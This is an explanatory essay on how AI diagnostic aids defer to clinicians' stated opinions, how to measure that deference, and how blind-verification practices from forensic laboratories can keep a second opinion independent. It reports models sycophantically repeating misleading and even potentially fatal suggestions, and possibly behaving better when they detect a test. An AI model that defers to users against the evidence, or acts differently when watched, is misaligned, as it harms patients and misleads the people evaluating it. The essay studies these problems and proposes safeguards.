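The misleading version comes closest to measuring added information, because the doctor has missed the diagnosis and any model that names it gives her new information. GPT-5 without reasoning named it in 75.5% of runs when it saw only the case, and in 65.1% when it also saw the misleading list. It would therefore have helped such a doctor more often if she had not shared her list.

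The models also repeated dangerous suggestions. Clinicians rated 246 of the misleading next steps by how much harm they could do. Of the steps that could have led to a patient's death, GPT-4o repeated 77.8% at least once in its 20 runs, compared with 11.1% for Gemini 3 Pro at its higher reasoning setting.

Lopez and colleagues tried several remedies:

- **Stated uncertainty.** They put a sentence such as "I am not confident in my reasoning" before the clinician's list. For GPT-5 this recovered the 10.4 points lost to the misleading list, and the models they tested kept the gains from the expert's list.
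- **An inexperienced user.** A system prompt that described the user as an inexperienced clinician also restored diagnostic accuracy. Neither prompt reliably stopped GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous steps.
- **A majority filter.** They discarded any next step that appeared in no more than half of the 20 runs. The share of potentially fatal suggestions that got through fell from 32.1% to 5.3%, and the filter kept 73.1% of the helpful steps.
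- **More reasoning.** With low to high reasoning, GPT-5's loss from the misleading list shrank to between 1.7 and 4.4 points. Claude and Gemini showed no such pattern.

The figures overstate how much the filter would help a doctor who asks only once. The 32.1% counts every suggestion that appeared at least once in 20 runs, so a rule that requires more than ten appearances must reduce it. A doctor who asks once would see fewer harmful suggestions than the 32.1% implies, even without the filter.

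The paper also recommends that users of easily swayed models get the model's list before they reveal their own. Researchers have since compared the two orders, doctor first and AI first, in a trial.

### When moving towards the user is rational

A competent user's opinion is evidence, so an aid should use it. A doctor at the bedside has information the model lacks, such as the patient's colour and the sound of the cough. If the model's estimate of the probability of sepsis is 30% and it is then told that a doctor who is right 80% of the time suspects sepsis, the estimate should rise to 63%. If the same doctor doubts it, the estimate should fall to 10%. A large user effect in the two-by-two table could therefore come from a model that reasons correctly.

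But an aid can be perfectly rational and still only ratify. Take again the user who is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, and an aid whose own evidence is right on 70%, with independent errors. Suppose the aid now sees the user's answer and combines it correctly with its own evidence:

| The aid's own evidence | Correct probability that the user is right | The aid's yes-or-no answer | User's estimate if she counts her view twice |
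|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the user | 90% | Agrees with the user | 97% |
| Contradicts the user | 63% | Agrees with the user | 87% |

The user's view is the stronger evidence, so the aid always repeats her answer. This raises its accuracy from 70% to 80%, but its answers now give her no new information. If it reported a probability instead, she could see which of her answers to recheck, but only if she knew that the probability already took her opinion into account. If she counted her opinion again, she would become far too confident, like the participants in Batista and Griffiths's experiment. A second opinion should therefore come from a run that did not include the user's view, even if the model would have weighed that view sensibly.

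A model can also count an opinion twice if the opinion appears in two places. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026), which compares models' updates with exact calculations, suggests that strong models can avoid this mistake when the problem is tidy and repetitions are clearly labeled, which they rarely are in a conversation with a doctor. Opus and Sol updated by exactly the right amount when they received a new report, and they correctly made almost no distinction between a word-for-word copy of an old report and a paraphrase of it.

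Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that models defer to users as part of a general tendency to revise answers based on whatever the prompt contains. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 on multiple-choice questions that came with a claim supporting a wrong answer. The models followed the claim most often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a lookup tool, less often when it came from the user, and least often when it came from a neutral third party. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, the models that changed their answers mostly switched to the source's.

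The same habit makes it hard to reduce sycophancy without also making a model less responsive to reliable sources. In another comparison, where half of the claims were correct, Opus 5 adopted the user's answer in 21% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 78%. When a credible source made the suggestion, the figures were 27% and 98%. A buyer who looked only at the figures for users would choose Opus 5, but it also rejected most of the credible source's suggestions. Instructions against sycophancy made models less likely to adopt suggestions from either users or credible sources. In two small open models, the researchers disabled 1,000 internal weights that supported sycophancy, out of billions, and the models then also accepted fewer correct suggestions from reliable sources.

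Lopez and colleagues found a similar trade-off when a clinician argued with the model about its diagnosis. GPT-4o switched to the right answer every time the clinician argued for it, and to a wrong answer 97% of the time when the clinician argued for that. GPT-5 without reasoning accepted 86.4% of correct arguments and 45.7% of wrong ones. With high reasoning, it accepted 26.3% and 6.2%. Reasoning made it better at telling correct arguments from wrong ones, because it went from being about twice as likely to accept a correct argument to about four times as likely, but it also rejected most corrections.

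### Separating evidence from deference

An evaluator can find out how much of an aid's shift towards a user's view is justified by varying how accurate the prompt says the user is. If the prompt says she is right on half of all yes-or-no questions, her view provides no evidence, so a rational aid shouldn't move towards it. The shift should grow as her stated record improves. An aid that moves just as far when her record is no better than chance as when it is excellent is responding to the fact that she has an opinion, regardless of how reliable it is.

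Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, ran a version of this test with 308 multiple-choice medical questions. The prompt reported how often a physician and the AI had been right on nine earlier cases, and then gave the physician's answer to a new one. Claude Sonnet 5 responded like this:

| Physician's stated record | Followed the physician when they disagreed | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
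|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 9 | 2.4% | 18.6% | 1.1% |
| 3 of 9 | 3.1% | 16.9% | 1.8% |
| None given | 4.1% | 32.2% | 1.6% |
| 6 of 9 | 5.0% | 32.2% | 2.5% |
| 9 of 9 | 16.6% | 69.5% | 11.1% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that AI is easily persuaded, but this table hardly supports that for Sonnet 5. In the last row, the prompt included a record in which the physician had been right nine times and the AI wrong nine times. A model relying on that record should have followed the physician almost always, but Sonnet 5 kept its own answer in 83% of disagreements. It also accepted correct suggestions far more often than wrong ones, so it must have been evaluating them against the case. The weakness lies in the claimed record, which the model could not check and any user could make up.

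A statement of the user's competence can also carry irrelevant signals, such as the user's country. GPT-4o followed physicians from the United States in 6.4% of disagreements and physicians from Cameroon in 4.3%, although the case and the answer were the same. An evaluator who varies the user's job title should also vary some details that ought not to matter.

Another method is to attribute the same opinion to someone else. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) asked models for a probability under three conditions: with no opinion, with an opinion from a named but otherwise unknown person, and with the same opinion from the user. The shift from no opinion to the stranger's opinion measures how the model treats an opinion as evidence. Any further shift when "I" replaces the name is deference to the user.

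For GPT-4o mini, the user's opinion moved the answer by 0.40 in log-odds, enough to turn 50% into 60%. A stranger's opinion accounted for 0.32 of that, so most of the shift was not specific to the user. For the smallest Llama model, the user's opinion moved the answer by 1.16, and a stranger's opinion accounted for none of it. The method separates the two effects imperfectly, because a user who quotes only one person's opinion may seem to share it. It also can't show that the 0.32 shift toward the stranger's opinion was justified, because nobody knew anything about the stranger.

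A model whose answers shift little because of the user's stated view can still accept false claims from other sources. In *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026), putting the words "According to the verified source" before a wrong answer overturned 45% to 88% of correct trivia answers in seven of eight models. Models that the researchers had adjusted to stop deferring to users could still defer to the source. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) therefore tests four conditions: no comment, bare pressure from the user, a reference note with real evidence, and the same evidence introduced by "I think". A good model ignores the pressure and uses the evidence no matter who supplies it.

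Atwell and colleagues also compare each answer with a Bayesian calculation. They ask the model how likely the outcome is, and how likely some piece of evidence would be if the outcome did or didn't occur. Suppose the model gives a negotiation a 40% chance of success, and estimates that an early concession would happen in 60% of successful negotiations and 30% of failed ones. After a concession, its estimate should be 0.24/(0.24 + 0.18), or 57%. If it gives 70% to a user who expects a deal, its answer is 13 points higher than its own estimates imply.

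The models did poorly at this even without a user's opinion. Their typical error was about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and on average the user's opinion barely changed it. The opinion usually increased the error when a model had already moved too far, and usually reduced it, by luck, when the model had moved too little. The calculation also leaves the user's opinion out of the evidence, so it treats any shift towards that opinion as unjustified and doesn't resolve the original objection.

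An evaluator who has logged users' views and the eventual outcomes can calculate how much weight a user's opinion deserves. Suppose the percentages in the first table were probabilities the aid had stated, rather than shares of runs. The aid's answers to a user who leans yes and one who leans no would then differ by an average of 2.39 in log-odds. That is the right difference for a user who is correct 77% of the time and whose opinion is independent of the file. For a user who is correct 60% of the time, the right difference is 0.81, so the aid would be giving her opinion about three times the weight it deserves.

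The independence of the doctor's opinion matters as much as its accuracy. If she formed it from the same file that was given to the model, the model's estimate already reflects most of her evidence and should change much less in response to her opinion. It should change more if she has examined the patient.

Some opinions deserve no weight, whatever the user's track record. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,391 cases. A simulated patient insisted on a diagnosis over three turns without adding any symptoms. The diagnosis could be correct, wrong but plausible, unrelated to the case, or an invented disease. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the plausible wrong diagnosis in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. Nobody can have evidence of a disease that doesn't exist, so the conversations about an invented disease measure deference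 alone. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted the invented disease in 0% of them, GPT-5.6 Luna in 2.8%, and Gemma 3 27B, an older open model, in half.

The study also included two patients who named no disease: one asked a follow-up question, and the other expressed mild doubt. Mild doubt changed the leading diagnosis more often than most of the patients who proposed a diagnosis did. When the patient proposed a plausible wrong diagnosis, Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of conversations, usually to a disease the patient had not mentioned. An evaluator who counted every change as sycophancy would have reported more than twice the actual rate of agreement with the patient, while one who counted only agreement would have missed most of the changes.

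### Practical faults

Changing who states an opinion often changes other things by accident. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) points out that a note from the system usually comes before the question and a note from the user after it, so comparing the two also compares their positions. The opinion's position and wording should stay the same, and only the name of its holder should change. Mentioning an answer may also be enough to make a model choose it. *AfriSyCo* (2026) includes a condition that mentions the wrong answer but tells the model not to rely on it, which separates the effect of seeing an answer from the effect of someone endorsing it.

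Test prompts are usually tidier than real ones. *SyPS* (2026) warns that a single neutral prompt may underestimate sycophancy, because real users express confidence, distress or a wish for approval. Evaluators can take prompts from their own logs and change only the user's stated opinion. If they have to invent some, they can ask people to rate how realistic the conversations are, as *Recalling Too Well* (2026) did. Annotators rated 90% of its invented science conversations as at least partly realistic, compared with 94% of genuine ones, but only 76% of its invented conversations about moral questions.

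Free-text answers are harder to score. According to *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), models often mix agreement and correction in the same reply, and a reader may miss the correction. It is safer to have the aid give a probability or a ranked list along with its explanation, and to score the probability or list.

Random variation between runs can look like an effect of the user. In Liu and colleagues' study, when the user stated a wrong belief, 12.1% of the correct answers from DeepSeek without reasoning became wrong and 18.4% became uncertain. Yet its overall accuracy fell by no more than 5.2 points, so many other answers must have become correct even though the user had argued against the correct answer. Sycophancy can't explain those gains, and some of the losses were probably random too. To measure this variation, an evaluator can repeat the run without a user view and count how often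 the answers still change.

Twenty runs per combination are also too few to tell whether the user's stated view influences the aid's answer more than the evidence does. At that sample size, the gap between 70% and 60% in the first table has a standard error of 15 points and could easily be due to chance. An evaluator would need about 350 independent runs of each of the two conflicting combinations to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size. Most of those runs should use different cases.

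A model may behave better if it detects that it is being tested. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) cites an experiment by Kim and Khashabi in which models accepted an objection more often in conversation than they accepted the same kind of objection in an evaluation task. Shapira and colleagues found little difference between telling models that the user would see the answer and telling them that only a private grader would, which suggests that the format of the prompt matters more than the audience. Neither result rules out that a model detects an artificial case. Running edited versions of real cases through the software the doctors use gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested.

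Finally, the run without a user view may still contain one. A referral that reads "?sepsis, antibiotics started" reveals what the doctor thinks even if she doesn't say so in her question, just as her orders did in the hospital's risk score. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) tests wrong claims attributed to a clinician mentioned in the medical record, and reports that even GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 occasionally gave way to pressure from users. Chatbots that remember earlier conversations can also carry over an opinion the user gave in one of them.

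The user's view may also appear in the notes, orders, chat history and stored memory, so the evaluator should remove those traces or rewrite them to match the view under test. If the prompt says the doctor suspects sepsis but her note still says "probably viral", the aid receives two opinions from her, and the measured effect of her stated view will be too small. To check the edits, a colleague can read the stripped files and guess what each doctor believed. If the colleague guesses correctly more often than someone who saw only the test results and measurements, the files still contain some of the doctors' opinions.

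## Blind verification in routine work

An evaluator preparing a test has time to remove a doctor's opinion from the files. In everyday work, people who ask for a second opinion have usually formed their own, and they tend to mention it. Forensic laboratories have worked on this problem since 2004, when several experts in a row confirmed the same wrong fingerprint match.

### The Madrid fingerprint

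On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a plastic bag of detonators and sent the FBI a digital image. The FBI's database search returned a list of similar prints, and on 19 March an examiner concluded that the print belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A second examiner verified the match, and the head of the unit agreed. In April, the Spanish police told the FBI that the print wasn't Mayfield's, but the FBI kept to its conclusion and arrested him on 6 May. He went free on 20 May, the day after the Spanish police reported that they had traced the print to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud, according to *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General.

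Mayfield's and Daoud's prints were unusually alike, with up to ten ridge details in the same relative positions. The FBI had claimed 15, but the Office of the Inspector General found that the other five did not exist on Daoud's finger. The examiner had apparently seen them in Mayfield's clear print and then thought they were in the much poorer mark too, which the investigators called circular reasoning.

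The verifier, John Massey, knew that a colleague had already declared a match. He declined an interview and left no notes, so nobody can tell how much that knowledge influenced him. Other witnesses described him as careful and independent. The unit chief, Michael Wieners, said that his high regard for the two examiners had biased his own review, but he was not the official verifier and had only looked over their results.

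The investigators did not find enough evidence to conclude that the verification procedure had contributed to the error, partly because Kenneth Moses, a court-appointed expert, also declared a match. Moses had no FBI colleagues to offend, but he was reviewing an existing identification, so he too knew the first conclusion. A simpler explanation for his mistake is that the prints were alike enough to mislead a competent examiner working alone. A search through tens of millions of prints will turn up some close resemblances, and blind verification gives little protection when both examiners find the same resemblance convincing.

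The record of disagreements is better evidence against the procedure. Wieners had led the unit since 2001 and had never had to settle a dispute between an examiner and a verifier, although the unit had completed thousands of identifications. Perhaps the examiners were cautious because they knew someone would check their work, or perhaps the verifiers hardly ever objected.

A verifier's agreement is much stronger evidence that a match is correct when she works independently. Suppose 1% of declared matches are wrong, and an independent verifier would reject 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. If she agrees with a match, the chance that it is wrong falls from 1% to 0.22%. Now suppose she goes along with her colleague nine times out of ten, whatever the prints look like, and judges independently in the rest. Her agreement then lowers the chance of error only from 1% to 0.93%.

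### Keeping the verifier blind

In blind verification, the second examiner repeats the examination without knowing what the first one concluded. That conclusion can be hard to hide. The FBI verified only matches, so a verifier could infer from the request alone that the first examiner had found a match.

An FBI review team proposed adding decoys. Once per report, the verifier would receive an extra pair of prints along with the real pair, and up to 10% of these packages would contain no match. The Office of the Inspector General objected that a verifier could tell which check in a report was the blind one and relax for the others. It recommended putting non-matching pairs into a small share of all verifications and having someone other than the first examiner choose them. One of its consultants doubted that the laboratory could find enough decoys, because verifiers can quickly dismiss easy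 ones and prints that nearly match are rare.

The FBI tried making decoys but gave up because the work was difficult and slow. According to *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), the laboratory instead introduced blind verification for cases that depend on a single print. Verifiers also received prints that the first examiner had excluded or found inconclusive, so real non-matches served the same purpose as decoys. A supervisor picked a verifier from another team and gave her only one unannotated photograph of the print, because a second copy would have suggested that her colleague had found a match. The supervisor also left out screen images from the database, which would have revealed that the computer had proposed the suspect. Examiners told the investigators that they couldn't guess the earlier conclusion.

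Verifiers in other cases still knew that a colleague had declared a match. Even so, every examiner interviewed in the follow-up could recall at least a few disagreements, which suggests that verifiers had become more willing to object. The laboratory also began to log each disagreement in the case file. It did not adopt a recommendation to start again with new examiners whenever a verifier refuses to confirm a match. Instead, the two examiners first discuss their findings, which saves time but allows one to persuade the other to change their conclusion.

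The FBI also had examiners repeat 174 old single-print matches blind, and they confirmed all of them. This is reassuring about the old matches, but it can't show that blind verification catches errors, since there may have been none to catch. An FBI accuracy study is more informative because several examiners independently judged the same pairs of prints. A second examiner's judgement would have exposed every false match and most of the false exclusions.

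Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, call non-blind verification "worse than ineffective" because it looks like independent support. They cite the only empirical study of verification in firearms work, where an examiner judges whether two bullets or cartridge cases came from the same gun. The odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner did not know the first one's conclusion. If non-blind verifiers disagreed in 5% of cases, for example, blind verifiers would disagree in about 21%. The gap was wider when the first examiner had the higher professional status. But the study used real cases in which nobody knew the correct answer, so some of the extra disagreements could have been mistakes by the blind examiners. The study therefore shows that verifiers defer to colleagues, but it doesn't establish that non-blind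 verification is worse than ineffective.

Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019) report in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* that, at their forensic laboratory in Houston, the two examiners reached different conclusions in eight of 40 blind firearms verifications. They settled all eight by discussion, without calling in a third examiner. Someone reading only the final reports would have thought the examiners had agreed in all 40 cases, so a laboratory also needs to keep the original conclusions.

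### Evidence first, suspect second

A blind verifier can still make the mistake that produced the five non-existent details in the Madrid print. If she studies the suspect's clear print first, she will know what to look for in the mark. Linear sequential unmasking is a procedure that controls the order in which an examiner receives information. Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, set it out roughly as follows:

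1. The examiner studies the mark from the crime scene alone. She records the details she sees and how confident she is of each.
2. She then receives the suspect's print and compares the two.
3. If the comparison makes her see the mark differently, she logs the change and leaves the original record as it was.
4. The laboratory limits the changes she may make.

An earlier version from 2008 set no limits on changes and only required the examiner to document them. Dror and colleagues argue that documentation makes bias easier to see but doesn't prevent it. They suggest capping the number of changes, or letting examiners add details but not delete them. The second rule would not have helped in the Madrid case, where the trouble came from additions. They also suggest tying the limits to the examiner's confidence, so that she can freely revise a detail she had marked as doubtful but needs a colleague's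 blind review to change one she had marked as certain. This seems the best of their options, because the suspect's print sometimes reveals an oversight, and a fixed cap would force the examiner to leave it uncorrected.

The FBI adopted the basic sequence after the Madrid error. Its examiners now mark the details they see on one photograph before they look at any suspect's print, and they mark anything they notice later on a second photograph. The extra paperwork takes time, and the inspector general's office had warned that the laboratory would need many more staff or fewer cases. It had also warned against comparing an examiner's output under the new rules with earlier figures.

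The expanded version of the procedure covers work with no suspect's sample to hold back. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* lists three criteria for ordering information: how biasing, how objective and how relevant it is. A pathologist would examine the body before reading the police theory of the death. *Biased and Biasing* gives the example of a detective who watches the security video before reading the eyewitness statements. The criteria can conflict. A witness may be the most relevant source but also the least objective, so someone has to decide the order case by case.

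That person can be a case manager, who reads the whole file and passes on only what the examiner needs. For a fingerprint, the case manager might pass on that the mark came from a curved bottle, which affects its shape, and hold back the confession. But some information is both necessary and suggestive. Dror and colleagues mention handwriting samples, where the examiner can't study the letters without seeing the words. A case manager can delay such information but not remove it. The role also takes a trained person away from casework, and a laboratory with only two examiners may have nobody to spare. It could exchange cases with another small laboratory if each sends the evidence without its conclusion.

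### Test cases in the normal workload

Blind verification shows whether two people agree, but they may agree on a wrong answer. Houston's laboratory mixes invented cases with known answers into examiners' normal work to find out how often they are right. Its quality staff make up a suspect, an address and an offence, prepare the evidence, and submit it under the name of a real police officer who has agreed to this. The laboratory aims for invented cases to make up 5% of each section's cases.

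Between September 2015 and the end of 2018, the laboratory submitted 973 blind samples, including the firearms verifications. Examiners completed 901, all satisfactorily, and recognised 51 as tests. Recognition was most common among firearms examiners (3 of 25) and drug analysts (31 of 284). The clues included forms with handwriting too neat for a police officer's and a crowbar with fingerprints where nobody would hold it. One examiner correctly identified a test because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never handled it. The laboratory gives a coffee-shop gift card for each correct guess and charges a dollar for a wrong one. The reward brings in useful reports, but Hundl and colleagues say it also made examiners unusually alert to tests. An examiner who suspects a test may take more care with it.

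The perfect record is less impressive when broken down by type of test. Of the 901 samples, 381 were toxicology tests, mostly for alcohol in blood, and 107 were fingerprint comparisons. With no errors in 107 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as 2.8%. (A case can contain several prints. *Latent print quality in blind proficiency testing* (Gardner, Neuman and Kelley, 2021) describes 144 cases with 376 prints.) Staff made the marks for the fingerprint tests, and examiners searched for them only in a local database. Probably few of these tests included a stranger's print as similar to the true source's as Mayfield's was to Daoud's.

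A case could also be rated "satisfactory" despite a mistake in handling. In one drug case, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box requesting fingerprint tests on the packaging. The case passed because they reported the right drug, but a real investigation would have lost the fingerprints. A test of the analyst's chemistry alone would have missed this mistake, which led the laboratory to add another check.

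Supplies cost about $30,000 in 2018, nearly all of it for blood samples. The laboratory spent a similar amount, $28,000, on ordinary proficiency tests. Labour costs more. Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme like theirs needs at least two full-time employees, which many small laboratories could not afford.

### A trial with doctors and an AI

Doctors who consult a chatbot also face the question of who should answer first. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested both orders with 70 physicians, who worked through up to six written cases in an hour. The physicians used a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse each case independently and then compare its analysis with the doctor's.

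In the AI-first group, doctors pasted the case into the AI, read its five diagnoses and seven next steps, and then wrote their own answers. In the AI-second group, doctors first wrote up to three diagnoses and three next steps using ordinary resources such as Google. They then pasted the case and their answers into the AI, read its analysis, and could revise their answers. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from scored its diagnoses, reasoning and next steps.

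The AI-first group averaged 85% and the AI-second group 82%, compared with 75% for doctors without AI. The AI alone averaged 87%. The three-point gap between the AI-first and AI-second groups could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

The 75% comes from the AI-second doctors' own answers before they consulted the AI, so their improvement to 82% includes any mistakes they would have corrected on a second look without help. A group that reviewed its answers after a pause, without the AI, would have separated the effect of the AI from the effect of a second look.

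After the trial, Everett and colleagues checked how often all of a doctor's initial answers also appeared in the AI's supposedly independent analysis. They used a random sample of 58 cases, with 29 from each group:

| Group | Doctor had seen the AI's list | AI had seen the doctor's list | All three diagnoses in the AI's list | All next steps in the AI's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | Yes | No | 3% | 24% |
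| AI second | No | Yes | 48% | 52% |

For diagnoses, that is one case compared with 14. If the cases were independent, chance would produce a split this lopsided less than once in 10,000 samples. The order clearly made a difference, and the researchers conclude that the AI anchored on the doctors' answers. They also found that the doctor's view swayed the AI even when it was instructed to disregard that view.

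The table can't show how large this influence was, because the AI saw the doctor's list in the AI-second group, while the doctor saw the AI's list in the AI-first group. The 3% therefore doesn't measure the overlap between a doctor and an AI working separately. If the AI-first doctors borrowed from the AI's list, they raised the overlap, and the comparison understates how much the AI copied. If they deliberately added diagnoses that the AI had missed, they lowered the overlap, and the comparison overstates the copying.

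The researchers could still find out by running the AI on the same cases without the AI-second doctors' lists and counting how many of those doctors' diagnoses it named. Lopez and colleagues did similar runs in their study of content steering. Their models often named several of an expert's diagnoses without having seen them, so the figure for separate work might be well above 3%.

The AI-second doctors may still have learned from the AI despite the overlap, since their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they read its analysis. But when the AI repeated all three of a doctor's diagnoses, the doctor could not know whether it would have reached them without seeing them first. In both groups, at least 96% of doctors said the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their diagnoses. The trial ended in January 2025, and newer models may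 copy less.

### Record, run, lock and compare

Each order in the trial kept only one side independent. The AI-first doctors had seen the AI's answer before they gave their own, and in the AI-second group the AI had seen the doctor's. A hospital can keep both independent with a procedure of four steps:

1. **Record.** The doctor enters her leading diagnoses, with a probability for each, and the next steps she would take. She enters what she has observed in a separate field.
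2. **Run.** The software sends the case and her observations to the aid in a fresh conversation, without her conclusions or anything from earlier chats.
3. **Lock.** The software stores both answers with the time and the model version before it shows either side the other's answer. Nobody can edit them afterwards.
4. **Compare.** The doctor sees which diagnoses both lists contain and which appear in only one. If she changes her mind, she logs the change and the reason.

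The software here does the work of the case manager and the blind verifier, so even a doctor who works alone can use the procedure. It has to withhold her conclusions from the aid entirely, since an instruction to ignore them did not always work in the trial. Recording her view before she sees the aid's answer also keeps that answer from influencing it.

The doctor's and the AI's lists should be equally long, because a longer AI list is more likely to contain whatever the doctor wrote. In the trial, the AI gave five diagnoses and seven next steps, while the doctor gave three of each.

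After the comparison, the doctor can show the aid her list and argue with it. This may well improve the final decision, but the software should save the discussion separately, because any agreement the aid then reaches is no longer independent. Supervisors can also use the locked answers. If a department's doctors and its aid never disagree, someone should check whether the doctors' conclusions are reaching the aid through the notes. If the doctors always change their answers to match the aid's, they may have automation bias.

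The main drawback is the extra time. Doctors in the AI-second group spent 57 seconds longer on each case than those in the AI-first group, a difference that could be due to chance. Without the six participants who had not followed the instructions, the gap was 92 seconds, which would add about half an hour over 20 patients a day. A hospital could reserve the procedure for serious decisions and a random sample of ordinary ones. In an emergency, the doctor should be able to skip it, and the software should log that she did. Someone also has to read some of the entries, because a busy doctor can complete the form by typing "unclear" in every field.

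### Withholding the conclusion without losing the evidence

The more serious objection is that the doctor's view contains information. She has examined the patient, and an aid that knows nothing of what she found will give a worse answer. Lopez and colleagues found that models named the correct diagnosis much more often when they saw an expert's list, although some of that gain may have been copying. The separate field for observations is meant to give the aid her evidence without her opinion. In practice, the line between them is not always clear:

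| The doctor's entry | Send it to the aid at first? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Breathing 28 times a minute" | Yes | An observation that a colleague could check |
| "Looks septic" | No | A conclusion |
| "Skin mottled, worse than an hour ago" | Yes | What she saw when she thought "looks septic" |
| "Husband says she has been confused since this morning" | Yes | A report with a named source |
| "No stiffness in the neck" | Yes, if the ward checks every such patient | Otherwise it reveals that she suspected meningitis |
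| "Antibiotics started at 14:00" | Only in a second run | Relevant to the results, but also reveals her suspicion |

Even a plain observation, such as the entry about the neck, can reflect the doctor's opinion, because she looks for signs of the diseases she has in mind. A fixed checklist reduces this problem because every patient with a fever then has the same entries, whatever the doctor suspects. But it takes longer to fill in and leaves out unusual signs that nobody thought to list. The software can have a free-text box for such signs and mark them as the doctor's own choice.

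The antibiotics are harder to deal with because a blood culture taken after treatment has begun may show no bacteria even in a patient with sepsis, and an aid without the treatment record could misread the result. Sequential unmasking addresses this by running the aid twice. The software locks the answer the aid gives without the treatment record, then runs the aid again with the record included. If sepsis moves from fourth place to first in the second run, the doctor can see that the change followed from her own order. She can then ask whether the order is evidence of sepsis or only passes her own opinion to the aid. The software should label the first answer as incomplete, since it may be unsafe to act on by itself.

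Some of what an experienced doctor or nurse knows won't fit into any field. She may feel that a patient is about to get worse without being able to say why. Her recorded view still includes this knowledge, and she can weigh it against the aid's answer when she compares the two.

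## Finding out the truth without help from the user or the aid

After the software locks the doctor's answer (H) and the aid's answer (A), someone must establish the true outcome (Y) from a source that neither answer could influence. If the doctor's belief or the aid's output affects the recorded outcome, comparing P(Y | H, A) with P(Y | H) can show that the aid added information when it added none.

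Even an aid that answers at random can pass the test if its user's final judgment is recorded as the truth. Suppose a doctor notes her diagnosis and then sees a random yes or no from the aid. When they disagree, she changes her diagnosis to match the aid one time in five, and the hospital records her final diagnosis as the outcome. The aid then appears to be right in 60% of cases, made up of the 50% where it agreed with her by chance and the 10% where she switched to match it. It also appears to add information. Among the patients she first thought were ill, 100% of those who got a yes from the aid are recorded as ill, compared with 80% of those who got a no.

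### Misses that nobody looks for

Evaluators also go wrong when they learn the truth only about the cases the aid flagged. Suppose 1,000 cars pass a checkpoint and 100 carry contraband. A useless device alarms on 200 cars at random, and the officers search only those:

| | Contraband | No contraband |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm, officers search | 20 | 180 |
| No alarm, officers wave the car through | 80 | 720 |

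The device missed 80 of the 100 cars with contraband, but the officers see only the top row. They know of 20 cars with contraband, and the device alarmed on all 20, so it seems to them never to miss. This distortion is called verification bias. The 180 fruitless searches ought to worry them, but people remember finds better, and an operator can always suggest that the driver had carried something the day before.

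Officers found contraband in 10% of the cars they searched, the same share as in the whole queue, so the alarms did no better than chance. But the officers can't make that comparison, because they have never searched a car that didn't set off an alarm.

Now suppose the operator is good at spotting nervous drivers, and his suspicion tips the antenna towards 200 cars, 30% of which carry contraband. The officers find contraband in 60 cars, three times as many as before. Even someone who knew the base rate would be impressed, but the operator would have found the same 60 without the device.

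Searching every car would not reveal that this device adds nothing to the operator's suspicion. The officers would find contraband in 40 of the 800 cars that drew no alarm, or 5%, so the cars that did draw one would be six times as likely to carry it. The evaluator also needs a record of which cars the operator suspected, which would show that the device alarmed on all of those cars and no others.

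### The GT200's record in the field

Thai agencies bought 1,354 GT200s between 2005 and 2010 for more than 1.13 billion baht. According to Thai PBS World's *GT200*, the device was often credited with detecting explosives in Thailand's deep South, where there is a long-running insurgency. Siam Voices' *Thai army still uses fraudulent bomb-sniffing GT200 device* (2012) reports that in July 2012, more than two years after the GT200 failed its controlled test, the defence minister still insisted that it had found many bombs. Soldiers carrying a GT200 may well have found many bombs, because they searched where they had reason to expect them.

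Colonel Thaweesak Chantharasin, a bomb disposal commander, told Parnpeth in *Army places full confidence in GT 200* that the GT 200 had located 94 guns, including legal ones, in four hours at one checkpoint. He did not say how many vehicles the soldiers searched or how many guns passed through in the vehicles they didn't search, so we can't tell whether the device did better than random searches. Those would also have found many guns if many drivers in the area carried them.

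The readings were also vague enough to fit almost any find. The Working Group on Justice for Peace's *Faulty Bomb Detection in Thailand* (2009) notes that the antenna indicates only a direction or an area, and that soldiers who search a large enough area in a war zone can always find gunpowder or explosives. At one villager's house, the device pointed at the top of a coconut tree, and a soldier found a plastic bag of vegetable oil.

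An army sergeant told Jehha (*In praise of GT200 bomb detector*) that the GT200 had never failed him in three years. But he would usually have learned of a miss only if a bomb had exploded somewhere he had just cleared. He tested the device each day by asking a colleague to hide a bomb in the camp. This would have been a good test if the colleague had stayed away during the search and someone had counted the failures.

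Few outcomes come to light without a search. A gun that gets past a checkpoint leaves no evidence of the miss, but a bomb that explodes does. In October 2009, soldiers used the GT200 bomb detector to check a suspicious car in one town and, 13 days later, a motorcycle in another. The device found nothing, and both vehicles blew up a few minutes after the checks. Public doubts about the device grew after these bombings, but the security forces insisted that the bombers had taken the motorcycle away and brought it back after the check, according to Prateepchaikul, in *Is GT200 a bogus bomb detector like ADE-651?*

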